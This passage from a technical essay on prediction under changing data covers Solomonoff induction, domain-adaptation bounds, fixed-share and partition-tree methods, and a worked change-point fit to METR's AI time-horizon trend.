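| A record that the true source could not produce | No | The right rule may drop out |

### Changes within one record

Solomonoff's bound still covers a shift if the program for μ includes it. Such a program might specify that wind and humidity agree for 4,000 days and differ on 5% of days after that. If the instruction for the shift takes 25 extra bits, it adds 25 ln 2, or about 17, to the bound.

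The rule linking weather to rain can also change. Suppose the coastal station starts to count a day as rainy only if more than 5 mm falls, and a third of the humid days no longer qualify. Both rules fit all the earlier data, but neither is right after the change. Solomonoff's theorem still applies if a program describes the change, but K(μ) then has to include both the date of the change and the new rule.

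### New inputs under the same rule

The move inland changes how often each kind of day occurs but not the rule for rain, so it is a covariate shift in the sense used so far. *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) uses a stricter definition, which also requires that every input possible after the shift was possible in training. The humid days with a land wind break this condition. A common remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs, but the record contains no humid days with a land wind to reweight.

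A predictor that keeps updating still recovers quickly. On the first humid day with a land wind, it gives dry weather a probability of 8/9, but it rains. The predictor errs with probability 8/9 if it draws its forecast at random from its probabilities, and with certainty if it always picks the likelier outcome. The wind rule gave rain zero probability that day, so the rain rules it out, and the predictor makes no further errors.

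As with dominance, the total log loss of a weighted mixture exceeds that of any one member by at most log2(1/weight), and Ebtekar and colleagues note that this holds even if an adversary chooses the data. The humidity rule has no loss, so the mixture loses at most 13 bits in total. About 9.8 of these bits come from the coast, where the record eliminated other rules, and the other 3.2 come from the first day inland on which the wind rule fails. If the humidity rule's weight were 2^(−30), the loss on that day would be 20 bits instead of 3.2, but the predictor would still make only one error.

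Real weather is noisier, so one observation does not settle which rule is right. If each rule gives its prediction a probability of only 90%, a rainy day with humid air and a land wind is nine times as probable under the humidity rule. The odds on the wind rule fall from 8:1 to 8:9 after one such day, and to 8:81 after two. The limit of 13 bits on the extra log loss still holds.

The predictor has to see whether it rained. *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift* (2021) examines what a model can learn from new inputs alone. It assumes that the same classifier labels the data before and after the shift, and adds a prior belief about how uncertain the labels are given the inputs. New inputs can then provide some information about the classifier. They provide none in the noiseless example, because both rules give every day a definite label.

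### A predictor that stops updating

A frozen predictor still gives the wind rule a probability of 8/9 after any number of rainy days that contradict it. It errs on 8/9 of the humid days with a land wind, or about 16 days a year, for as long as the forecaster uses it. On the second such day, its total log loss exceeds 13 bits, the limit on the updating predictor's total loss.

Solomonoff's bound does not carry over, because it adds up the one-step errors of a predictor that has taken all the earlier data into account (*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, 2026).

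The prior also has a much larger effect on a frozen predictor, because the weights of the two rules determine its error rate on every day when the rules disagree. For a predictor that keeps updating, the weights determine the size of the error on a single day. If the weights were swapped, the frozen predictor would err on only one in nine of the days when the rules disagree, but nothing in the coastal record favors either choice. Testing the model on new coastal days would not help, because the rules agree on all of them.

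Most theory about frozen predictors concerns new data from the training distribution. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, limit their guarantees to this case. They point out that people in high-altitude cities have lower blood oxygen than people at sea level, so medical records from the two groups follow different distributions. Their bounds would not cover a diagnostic model trained on one group and used on the other.

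A network with fixed weights does not count as frozen here if it receives each day's outcome as part of its input and adjusts its later forecasts accordingly, because it is still updating.

### Rules for labels when the inputs have no pattern

Solomonoff's bound grows with the complexity of the inputs as well as the rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the example of telling black-and-white films from color ones. The rule is simple, but any realistic source of films is likely to be very complex, so the bound, K(μ) ln 2, gives little indication of how soon a predictor will learn the rule. If no program describes the source of the films, the theorem does not apply.

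*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves that P, the normalised universal predictor, can still learn the labels. In the simplest case, the symbols in odd positions are arbitrary and each symbol in an even position repeats the one before it, as in 00 11 00 00 11. More generally, let f be a program that reads the record and either predicts the next symbol or abstains. If f always finishes its computation, makes infinitely many predictions and is always right on the actual sequence, then the probability that P gives to the symbols f predicts tends to 1. The theorem places no condition on the other symbols, so the inputs can change in frequency at any time.

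The proof compares two kinds of program. Take any program whose output contradicts f. Since f is computable, a machine can monitor the output and halt the program at its first wrong label, so the program prints one finite string and no more. For a record x, the probability M(x followed by the wrong label) is therefore at most a constant times m(x followed by the wrong label), where m is the probability that a random program prints exactly that string and halts. Replacing the last symbol changes m by at most a constant factor. This gives

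P(wrong label | x) ≤ constant · m(x followed by the right label) / M(x followed by the right label).

The ratio on the right tends to zero along every infinite sequence. For example, a program that prints exactly n coin tosses and halts has to specify where to stop. This typically takes about K(n) extra bits, and K(n) grows without limit.

Lattimore and colleagues took this fact about the ratio from an unpublished proof. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version, so they give a proof in their own paper. They prove that the squares of the predictor's errors on the patterned symbols have a finite sum, so the errors must tend to zero.

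#### Why normalisation matters

Without normalisation, the predictor can fail even on repeated symbols. Lattimore and colleagues first construct strings after which nearly all programs stop printing. They choose a number n and start with the empty string. Whenever the rising estimate of M for one continuation exceeds 2^(−n), they extend the string with the other symbol. Each extension discards more than 2^(−n) of the available probability, so the process must end. The two continuations of the final string then have a total probability of at most 2^(1−n). But the string has a probability of about 2^(−K(n)) or more, because a program can build it from n. If n is 30 and takes 10 bits to describe, the chance that any symbol follows is at most about one in 500,000, ignoring constants.

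Joining such strings together gives a sequence with infinitely many points of this kind. If every symbol in that sequence is then doubled, each program that stopped at one of these points corresponds to a program, longer by a constant, that stops between the two copies of a symbol. These programs' share of the probability does not shrink to zero. M therefore gives the second copy a probability below some fixed number less than 1 at infinitely many steps, although the pattern has never failed.

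The missing probability goes to the possibility that the sequence ends, not to the wrong symbol, so P converges. Most results about universal prediction do not depend on normalisation, and Lattimore and colleagues were surprised that this one does.

#### How many errors to expect

Convergence alone does not limit the number of errors. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the total probability of wrong labels is at most proportional to the description length of f. The answer is no. Even if every label is 0, Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that some lists of N inputs, for infinitely many N, lead to a total of at least a constant times

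log N / (log log N)^2.

This grows very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 1 for a million labels and 10 for 2^1000 labels.

The total can grow because the predictor also predicts the inputs. The probability of a wrong label after the record x is the weight of the programs that print x and then the wrong label, divided by the weight of all programs that print x and then continue. Arbitrary inputs keep making the record less probable, which shrinks the divisor. A program with a tiny weight and a wrong rule can then regain influence if it happens to have predicted the inputs correctly.

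The sum of the squared errors stays finite. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's bound on this sum is proportional to k^4 · 2^(2k) for a general pattern with a k-bit program, and to k^3 (log k)^4 for a classifier that runs within a fixed computable time limit. With k = 20, the first expression is about 2 × 10^17 and the second about 3 million. Both bounds have unspecified constants, so they show how the bound on the sum grows with k but not how many errors to expect.

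Online algorithmic probability, an older variant, avoids the problem by assigning probabilities only to the labels. It takes the inputs as given, so a new input does not change the weight of any rule. For a k-bit classifier, the total probability of wrong labels is at most k ln 2 plus a constant, whatever the inputs. The proof takes logarithms, as in the persistence theorem, and uses the fact that the whole list of labels has probability at least 2^(−k), up to a constant factor. For the humidity rule, with k = 13, the limit is about 9 plus the constant.

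These results assume that the rule is never wrong. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether P also learns a rule that gives only probabilities for the labels. The mixture of rain rules has a guarantee in that case, but only because it takes the weather readings as given and forecasts only the rain.

### Records that the source could not produce

Solomonoff's theorem averages over the records that μ can produce, and absolute continuity likewise concerns only events with positive probability under μ. If the actual record x has zero probability under μ, the ratio μ(xa)/μ(x) is undefined, so there is no true forecast for the predictor to approach.

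Such a record can arise when a model's forecasts enter its own data. Suppose the rain gauge in the valley breaks and the forecaster fills the gaps with forecasts drawn at random from the model's probabilities. On the first humid day with a land wind, the draw is "dry" with probability 8/9. If it is, the model treats the entry as an observation. A dry humid day contradicts the humidity rule, so the model discards that rule and becomes certain of the wind rule, even though nobody measured whether it rained.

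After the repair, a rainy day of the same kind eliminates the wind rule too. The universal predictor still includes other programs, such as one that switches from the wind rule to the humidity rule on that day. But the predictor's log loss then includes the bits needed to describe a change that never took place.

Entering the forecasts as inputs would prevent this, because inputs do not change the weights in online algorithmic probability. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that AIXI, the idealised agent, models its environment with a predictor of this type. The bound of k ln 2 holds for every list of inputs, including inputs that depend on the predictor's earlier choices.

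Even this bound does not help if the forecasts determine which outcomes anyone observes. Suppose an observer reads the gauge only when the model forecasts rain. If the model always picks the likelier outcome, it forecasts dry weather on every humid day with a land wind, so the observer never reads the gauge on those days and the wind rule is never corrected. If the model draws its forecasts at random, it forecasts rain on one in nine of those days, so the observer discovers the mistake after eight errors on average.

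### The bound from domain adaptation

Research on domain adaptation asks how well a classifier from one setting will do in another, and it does not require the classifier to keep learning. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that every classifier h in a chosen class satisfies

E_new(h) ≤ E_old(h) + d/2 + λ,

where E_old and E_new are its error rates before and after the shift. To find d, take any two classifiers in the class and measure how much their rate of disagreement differs between the two settings. The largest such difference, doubled, is d. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of E_old + E_new that any single classifier in the class achieves.

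To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. After the shift, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. Before the shift, that disagreement rate was at most E_old(h) + E_old(h*), and the shift raises it by at most d/2. Adding these terms gives the bound.

In the rain example, the class contains only the wind rule and the humidity rule. They never disagree on the coast and disagree on 5% of days inland, so d/2 is 5%. The humidity rule is right in both places, so λ is zero. The wind rule made no errors on the coast, so the bound on its inland error rate is 5%, which is also its actual rate. The humidity rule makes no errors inland but has the same bound, so the bound does not show which rule to use.

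The forecaster can estimate d before she has any rainfall data from the valley, because it depends only on the inputs. The estimate needs a lot of data, however. With m days of inputs from each place and a class of VC dimension v, a standard measure of how flexible a class is, the bound gains an extra term of

4 √((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

and then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Two rules that sometimes disagree form a class of dimension 1. With 10,000 days from each place and δ = 5%, the extra term is about 19 percentage points, nearly four times the quantity she wants to measure.

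Estimating λ requires labels from after the change, however much input data is available. When the coastal station raised its threshold to 5 mm, the inputs stayed the same, so d is zero. If 30% of days are humid and a third of those no longer count as rainy, the humidity rule is now wrong on 10% of days. No other rule has a lower combined error, so λ is 10%.

The domain-adaptation bound assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution before the shift and another after it, and a class of classifiers with limited flexibility. It is useful only if one classifier in that class does well in both settings. The bound applies to a frozen classifier, and neither the rule nor the distributions need to be computable or have a short description. The guarantees from algorithmic probability require a computable source or rule, an ideal predictor and an outcome after each forecast, but not independence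 or similar inputs. If the two rules disagreed on every day inland, the domain-adaptation bound would allow an error rate of 100%, while the updating predictor would err at most once.

A few labels from the new setting can compensate for much of the difference. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse learners that minimise a weighted average of the errors on old and new labels. In the rain example, one observed day with humid air, a land wind and rain is enough to give the humidity rule a lower average error than the wind rule, as long as the new labels have some weight.

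## Counting the cost of changes over time

In the rain example, the forecaster moved the model once. Many sources change repeatedly, as when a weather station replaces its gauge every few years. Statisticians call a source non-stationary if its law changes over time. As with a single change, Solomonoff's theorem applies if one program can compute all the laws and the date each takes effect.

A change-point is a time at which another law takes over. If nothing earlier in the record points to it, the program has to contain both its date and the new law, although it can describe the new law by how it differs from the old one. With k such changes in T steps, the extra description length is about

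log2 C(T, k) + the sum of K(new law | old law) over the k changes,

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k dates out of T. Multiplying the total by ln 2 gives the addition to the bound on squared error. Suppose a record has a million steps and each new law takes 50 bits.

| Changes | Bits for the dates | Bits for the new laws | Bound on the average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 178 | 500 | 0.0005 |
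| 227 | 3,070 | 11,350 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 80,800 | 500,000 | 0.40 |

Ten changes take about 680 bits to describe, and the bound then corresponds to an average error of about 1.5 percentage points in the stated probability. Ten thousand changes take about 580,000 bits, and the bound rises to a squared error of 0.40 per step. That is little better than guessing, since a forecaster who always says 50% on a noiseless binary sequence has a squared error of 0.5 per step.

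The errors can be nearly as large as this bound. Suppose the law changes every 100 steps, and each new law repeats a random block of 50 symbols. As with the repeated picture, the first copy of each block is unpredictable, so the average squared error over the whole record is at least 0.25.

Frequent changes add few bits to the program if they follow a pattern. If two laws alternate every 100 steps, the program needs to add only the second law and a loop, perhaps 60 bits for all 10,000 changes. A short program could also specify that the law changes at random on 1% of steps, along with the probability of each new law. The bound would then be small, but, as with the shop's new products, it would only ensure that the predictor's forecasts approach those of someone who does not know the current law either.

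### Fixed share

The universal predictor covers every computable schedule of changes, but nobody can run it. A practical forecaster can start from a list of N rules and give each a weight. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) note that an ordinary weighted mixture has regret of at most ln N (log2 N in bits) against the best single rule, however long the record. But there may be no single rule that predicts well over the whole record.

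Suppose rule A gives a 1 a probability of 90%, rule B gives it 10%, and A is right for the first 100,000 steps. B's weight relative to A's falls by about 2.54 bits per step, to about 2^(−254,000). If B then becomes right, its weight needs roughly another 100,000 steps to equal A's again.

In *Tracking the Best Expert*, Herbster and Warmuth (1998) solve this problem by moving a little weight between the rules after every observation. In their fixed-share method, the forecaster starts with equal weights and predicts with the weighted average of the rules' probabilities. After each outcome, she multiplies every rule's weight by the probability it gave that outcome and rescales the weights to add up to 1. She then takes a fraction α of each rule's weight and divides it equally among the other N − 1 rules.

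With 1,024 rules and α = 0.00001, the weight of a bad rule never falls much below one in 100 million. Rule B then catches up with A in only about 11 steps.

To derive the regret bound, consider every possible schedule that says which rule to use at each step. Fixed share makes exactly the same forecasts as a weighted mixture of all these schedules. The weight of a schedule is 1/N for its first rule, times α/(N − 1) for each switch and 1 − α for each step without one. As with the mixture of rain rules, the regret against any member is at most log2(1/weight), which for a schedule with k switches is at most

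log2 N + k log2(N − 1) + k log2(1/α) + (T − 1 − k) log2(1/(1 − α)).

For 1,024 rules, a million steps, ten switches and α = 0.00001, this gives 10 bits for the first rule, 100 for the ten later ones and about 180 for the dates, or about 290 bits in total. The forecaster doesn't have to list the schedules, because the method keeps only one weight per rule.

If she sets α to 0.001, expecting a thousand switches when only ten occur, the dates take about 1,540 bits to encode instead of 180. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* gives a way to tune α automatically. The extra loss is the same as for estimating a coin's bias, about 11 bits over a million steps. The method needs memory proportional to N times T, here about a billion numbers.

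Herbster and Warmuth also consider losses that never exceed 1 per step, which excludes log loss. For these losses, a variant of their method has regret of order k log N + k log(L/k), where L is the loss of the best schedule with k switches. This bound does not grow with the length of the record, so a long stretch in which one rule makes no errors does not increase it.

Fixed share can still predict badly if none of the listed rules is right after a change.

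### Partition tree weighting

A forecaster who cannot list the possible laws may still have a method that learns a fixed law from scratch. *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues, 2012) turns any such method into one that can handle changes. It averages over many ways of dividing the record into segments, restarting the method at the beginning of each segment.

The cuts follow a binary tree. Take a record of 2^d steps. With weight 1/2, the whole record is one segment. With the other 1/2, it splits into two equal halves, and each half faces the same choice again, down to single steps. If ρ(x) is the probability that the freshly started method gives to x, the mixture is

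PTW_d(x) = ½ ρ(x) + ½ PTW_(d−1)(first half of x) · PTW_(d−1)(second half of x),

where PTW_0 is simply ρ. A record of four steps has five possible partitions. The undivided record has weight 1/2, and each of the other four has weight 1/8.

If the law changes after step 2, this tree can separate the two laws with one cut. If it changes after step 1, the tree has to cut in the middle and then cut the first half, which gives the segments 1, 2 and 3–4. The method then restarts at step 3 and has to relearn the law, although the law has not changed there.

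This relearning accounts for most of the regret. At each level of the tree, a change-point lies strictly inside at most one block, so isolating k changes takes at most kd cuts. The resulting partition has at most kd + 1 segments, and its weight is at least 2^(−(2kd + 1)). If the basic method loses at most r bits while learning the law of one segment, the total regret is therefore at most

2kd + 1 + (kd + 1) r.

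Suppose the source is a coin whose bias changes ten times in 2^20 (about a million) steps. Describing the partition takes at most 401 bits. For the basic method, we can use the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, a refinement of Laplace's rule that loses at most ½ log2 n + 1 bits on n tosses. Over 201 segments, its loss is at most about 1,440 bits, so the total regret is at most about 1,840 bits. Coding the times of the ten changes directly and learning only the 11 real segments would take about 280 bits.

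In return, the forecaster needs neither a list of laws nor a switching rate, and she does not have to evaluate every partition separately. Only one block at each level of the tree is growing at any moment, so 21 running copies of the basic method are enough for a million steps. Veness and colleagues describe the additional time and memory as logarithmic in the length of the record, and report a better trade-off between computation and performance than competing algorithms in their experiments.

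### Why a new law may be cheap given the old one

Partition tree weighting discards everything learned at each cut, although a new law often has much in common with the old one. When the coastal station began to count only days with more than 5 mm of rain, the winds and the humidity did not change, so a program that already contained the old law needed only the new threshold.

*Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) gives a theory of when descriptions separate in this way. In ordinary causal inference, variables with no causal connection are statistically independent. Janzing and Schölkopf replace statistical independence with the absence of shared algorithmic information. Two objects x and y share no algorithmic information if K(x) + K(y) equals K(x, y), up to a constant, so that knowing one does not shorten the description of the other. This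 definition also applies to single objects, without repeated samples.

The same idea applies to the parts of a causal system. A mechanism is the rule that produces one variable from its direct causes. The probability of any combination of values is the product of the probabilities that the mechanisms assign. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) postulates that mechanisms are independent, meaning that the shortest description of the whole distribution consists of separate descriptions of its mechanisms.

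Suppose a system has 20 mechanisms, each with a 50-bit description, so its law takes about 1,000 bits. If a shift replaces one mechanism, the program needs about 4 bits to specify which one and 50 bits to describe its replacement. Ten such shifts in a million steps add about 720 bits, including the dates. If each shift required an entirely new law, they would add about 10,200 bits.

A learner benefits from this only if its parts match the mechanisms. In the rain example, 30% of days are humid, and a third of those stopped counting as rainy. A model that predicts rain from humidity has to change one number, the chance of rain on a humid day. Another model might store the chance of rain and the chances of humid air on rainy and on dry days. It has to change two numbers, the chance of rain from 30% to 20% and the chance of humid air on a dry day from zero to 12.5%.

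However, the independence is an assumption. *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015) derives it from the idea that a cause and the mechanism acting on it arise independently. That idea may be false for systems whose parts developed together. For example, a thermostat adjusts the heating to offset the weather outside, so its designer chose one mechanism to fit another. The paper also notes that causal directions are hard to define in physical systems whose parts influence each other, as the ocean and the atmosphere do.

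The postulate is hard to test directly. The 2009 paper reports the objection that nobody can fully determine a joint distribution, so a claim about its shortest description has little empirical content.

A shift may alter many mechanisms even if they are independent, so we must separately assume that it changes only a few. If that assumption fails, independence makes the new mechanisms harder to learn, because a learner that has worked out one knows nothing more about the others. If all 20 mechanisms change, it needs the full 1,000 bits again.

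### A change of slope in METR's time horizons

The same count can help decide whether a published trend has changed. METR, a research group, gives AI systems software tasks and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. For each system, it fits a curve to the success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. Its 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

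METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems on a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time was 196.5 days over the full series, but 88.6 days for systems released since 2024. A forecaster must therefore choose between one exponential trend and two joined at a change-point.

On a logarithmic scale, an exponential trend is a straight line. If the deviations from the line are independent and follow a bell curve, encoding n points takes (n/2) log2 R bits plus a constant, where R is the sum of the squared deviations. A second slope is worth storing to a precision of about ½ log2 n bits, and choosing one of the n release dates for the change takes log2 n bits. The change pays for itself only if it reduces R by a factor of more than

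n^(3/n).

With 16 points, the slope takes 2 bits and the date takes 4, so R has to fall by a factor of more than 1.68. With ten points, they take about 5 bits together, and the factor rises to 2.0.

The following fit illustrates this count and is not a reliable estimate. It uses the seven updated horizons in METR's January comparison and three early values from METR's first set of tasks, which the course page *AI Doubling Rate* lists. The fit excludes the later measurement in the final row.

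| AI system | Release | Measured horizon | One slope | Two slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 2.4 s | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 s | 6.9 s | 8.5 s |
| GPT-3.5 | Mar 2022 | 36 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 3.5 min | 5.0 min | 2.3 min |
| GPT-4, later version | Nov 2023 | 3.6 min | 12 min | 4.3 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 60 min | 68 min | 70 min |
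| o3 | Apr 2025 | 121 min | 83 min | 95 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 min | 94 min | 117 min |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 214 min | 125 min | 184 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 320 min | 187 min | 349 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 719 min | 245 min | 536 min |

The single line gives a doubling time of 188 days, close to METR's figure for the full series. The best change-point is November 2023, when the doubling time falls from 255 days to 118. Including this change reduces R by a factor of about 7, which saves 14 bits, but specifying the change takes 5. Taken literally, the remaining 9 bits give odds of about 500 to one in favor of the change. The true odds must be weaker, because METR measures all the systems on largely the same tasks, so their errors are not independent.

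The date of the change is also uncertain, because this table has no systems released between November 2023 and February 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in METR's series to October 2024 and puts its size at 40%, much smaller than in this fit. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different benchmark, finds that a single trend, doubling about every five months, fits its data from June 2023 to February 2026 well.

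Part of the apparent change may come from the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The steep part of the two-slope line begins at about 4 minutes, so steady progress would have looked faster there. The scale cannot explain all of the change, because the five systems from 2025 all had horizons above 30 minutes, and a line fitted to them alone also gives a doubling time of 118 days. But those systems cover only nine months, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range of four of these five horizons.

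#### Comparing the trends with later measurements

Claude Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. From there, METR's slower trend predicts about 6.9 hours for Opus 4.6, and its faster trend predicts about 9.4. METR's estimate was higher than both, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes one forecaster's similar surprise. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the forecaster raised this to 24 because the recent trend might be faster. Opus 4.6 reached about half of that forecast in February.

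METR corrected its method in March 2026. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a penalty term had made the fitted success curves too shallow, and that removing it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The January values in the table predate the correction. If we lower all five values from 2025 by 20%, the second slope still reduces R by a factor of nearly 6, but the two-slope forecast for Opus 4.6 falls from 8.9 hours to 6.6, which increases its error.

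Neither slope is certain to last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that the faster growth came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Once this takes up a large share of computing costs, companies cannot expand it as quickly, so the author expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. We can use the switching rate from fixed share to express the chance of another change. One change in ten systems suggests a rate of roughly one in ten, which gives a 41% chance of another change within the next five systems. A rate estimated from a single change is very uncertain, but it is a better starting point than assuming the latest slope will continue forever.

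#### When the tasks run out

To find where success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks on which a system often fails. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. None takes more than 30 hours. Once a system solves most of the long tasks, its horizon depends less on the data and more on the shape of the fitted curve.

METR shows this with Opus 4.6. If the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, a strictly better result than its real one, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve could have been steeper. Leaving out METR's public tasks lowers the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. That is 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of growth at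 one doubling every 118 days. The interval excludes the one-slope forecast of 4.1 hours, but many trends would fit inside it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since 8 May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The two-slope line reaches 16 hours in the middle of that month, and the single line reaches it in February 2027. Above 16 hours, a forecaster can't reliably tell whether a test such as "the longest horizon has doubled in the past 118 days" has been met. The persistence theorem bounds the failures of a test that always returns yes or no, so it doesn't apply once the forecaster lacks reliable measurements to run the test.

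In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues again described AI capabilities as getting harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The forecaster can switch to another measure, but its slope and change-points may differ. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, using an index that combines benchmark scores, found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at real work inside OpenAI and finds that the length of task its systems complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

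## Replacing the ideal predictor with a trained one

Fixed share and partition tree weighting run on ordinary computers, but each works well only on a limited range of sources. A forecaster who wants a program she can run that works well on a wide range of sources has to approximate the universal predictor, for instance with a trained neural network.

### Sequences that defeat a computable predictor

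Putnam's argument applies to every such program. Each computable predictor has a diagonal sequence, in which every symbol is one that the predictor gave at most a 50% chance. For Laplace's rule, if ties go to 0, this sequence is 0101… and so on. After the first 0, the rule gives another 0 a probability of 2/3, so the next symbol is 1, which restores the tie. Laplace's rule never gives the actual next symbol more than a 50% chance, even though the sequence just alternates between 0 and 1.

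On its diagonal sequence, a predictor has a squared error of at least 0.5 at every step, so its total error has no finite bound. How much this matters in practice depends on how complex the sequence is. A program that generates it needs a copy of the predictor and a few more instructions. For a large network, that copy may take billions of bits, and a source that emits the sequence may have to run the network at every step. An opponent with a copy of the model could produce such a sequence, but a natural process like the weather will not. Putnam's argument does not rule out that a network also fails on much simpler sequences.

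Sterkenburg considers a forecaster who tries to avoid the problem by computing the ideal forecast more and more accurately. She must eventually stop and announce a number. If a program decides when to stop, that program and the approximation together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies again. If no program can make that decision, the ideal forecast is not really available to her.

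### Approximations that never agree

Two universal predictors with different reference machines eventually agree on data from a computable source. Defenders of the theory cite this agreement when critics object that the choice of description language is arbitrary. When critics object that nobody can compute the forecasts, defenders point to computable approximations. Sven Neth argued in 2023, in a dilemma that Sterkenburg summarises, that defenders cannot give both answers, because computable approximations need not converge with one another.

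For example, let A be any computable predictor and D its diagonal sequence. Predictor B starts with half its weight on A and half on a source that emits D with certainty. B is computable too, so it also counts as an approximation for some choice of machine and time limit. Suppose the data follow D. After 20 symbols, A has given them a probability of at most 2^(−20), so B has moved all but about a millionth of its weight to D. B is now almost certain of the next symbol and becomes more confident with more data, while A gives each next symbol at most 50%. B also gives a probability close to 1 that D will continue forever, while A gives this zero probability.

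Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not apply here because absolute continuity fails. We could restore absolute continuity by allowing only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero. But then they would all rule out the same computable sequences in advance, which is a stronger assumption about the world than assuming it is computable. A forecaster who uses an approximation therefore has to defend her choice of description language directly, since she cannot count on the data to make it irrelevant.

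### Speed priors

One compromise is to penalise programs for their running time as well as their length. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior of this type, called a speed prior, in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse it together with a variant of their own:

S(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) / (steps p takes to print x), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

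Under this variant, all the strings that take more than a million steps to print together have a probability of at most one in a million.

Suppose a 200-bit program takes n^2 steps to print the first n symbols of a sequence. It contributes at least 2^(−200)/n^2 to S, so the total log loss is at most 200 + 2 log2 n bits. After a million symbols, this bound is 240 bits, compared with 200 for the ideal predictor. Filan and colleagues prove a bound with the same logarithmic growth for every source whose probabilities a program can estimate to within a constant factor in polynomial time. If such a source is deterministic, the number of wrong predictions also grows at most in proportion to log n.

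The forecaster gives up the finite limit on total error and any guarantee for sources that take longer to compute, but the predictor is still far too slow to use. Filan and colleagues' method for computing S takes doubly exponential time in general. If a record of n symbols took exactly 2^(2^n) steps, ten symbols would take about 10^308 steps. Schmidhuber's version takes only exponential time, but Filan and colleagues could prove its predictions reliable only for deterministic sequences.

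### How training can produce a mixture

A network can approximate a Bayesian mixture without searching through programs for each forecast. Suppose we train one on 1,000 records of coin tosses. Half come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and half from a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, but nothing in the records identifies the coin. About 500 records begin with heads, 450 from the first coin and 50 from the second. The next toss is also heads in about 405 of the 450 and 5 of the 50, or 410 of the 500. So after one head, forecasting another with 82% probability gives the lowest log loss. A Bayesian who started with equal weights on the two coins would make the same forecast.

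The argument works for any collection of sources. If each source ν supplies a share w_ν of the training sequences, a sequence begins with x with probability ξ(x), the sum of w_ν · ν(x) over all the sources. For any predictor ρ, the expected log loss on the first n symbols is

H_n + D_n(ξ ‖ ρ),

where H_n is the entropy of the mixture and D_n is the KL divergence between ξ and ρ. No training can reduce H_n. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if ρ gives every string of length n the same probability as ξ. A flexible enough network that reached the minimum would therefore forecast exactly as the mixture does. Such a network is not a frozen predictor, because it still updates on the record it reads.

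Li and Teng credit Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues with applying this argument to algorithmic probability. If random programs generate the training sequences, and we gradually relax the limits on the programs' length and running time, the mixture approaches the universal predictor. Grau-Moya and colleagues also tried this with real networks. An ordinary language model's sources are the kinds of text and task in its training data, and nobody knows their weights.

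Real training never reaches the minimum. The approximation gap η measures the remaining divergence, summed over the whole record. A gap of 0.1 bits over 1,000 symbols allows an average excess loss of 0.0001 bits per symbol, so the examples below assume a very accurate network.

### The error on a rare source

Li and Teng prove that if the gap is at most η, then for every source of weight w in the mixture,

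expected total squared error ≤ 1.10 · (log2(1/w) + η/w).

For a source of weight w = 2^(−20), the exact mixture's bound of ln 2 · log2(1/w) is about 14. With a gap of 0.1 bits, the bound rises to about 115,000. Only about one training sequence in a million comes from this source, so an extra loss of 100,000 bits on each of its sequences would add about 0.1 bits to the average training loss.

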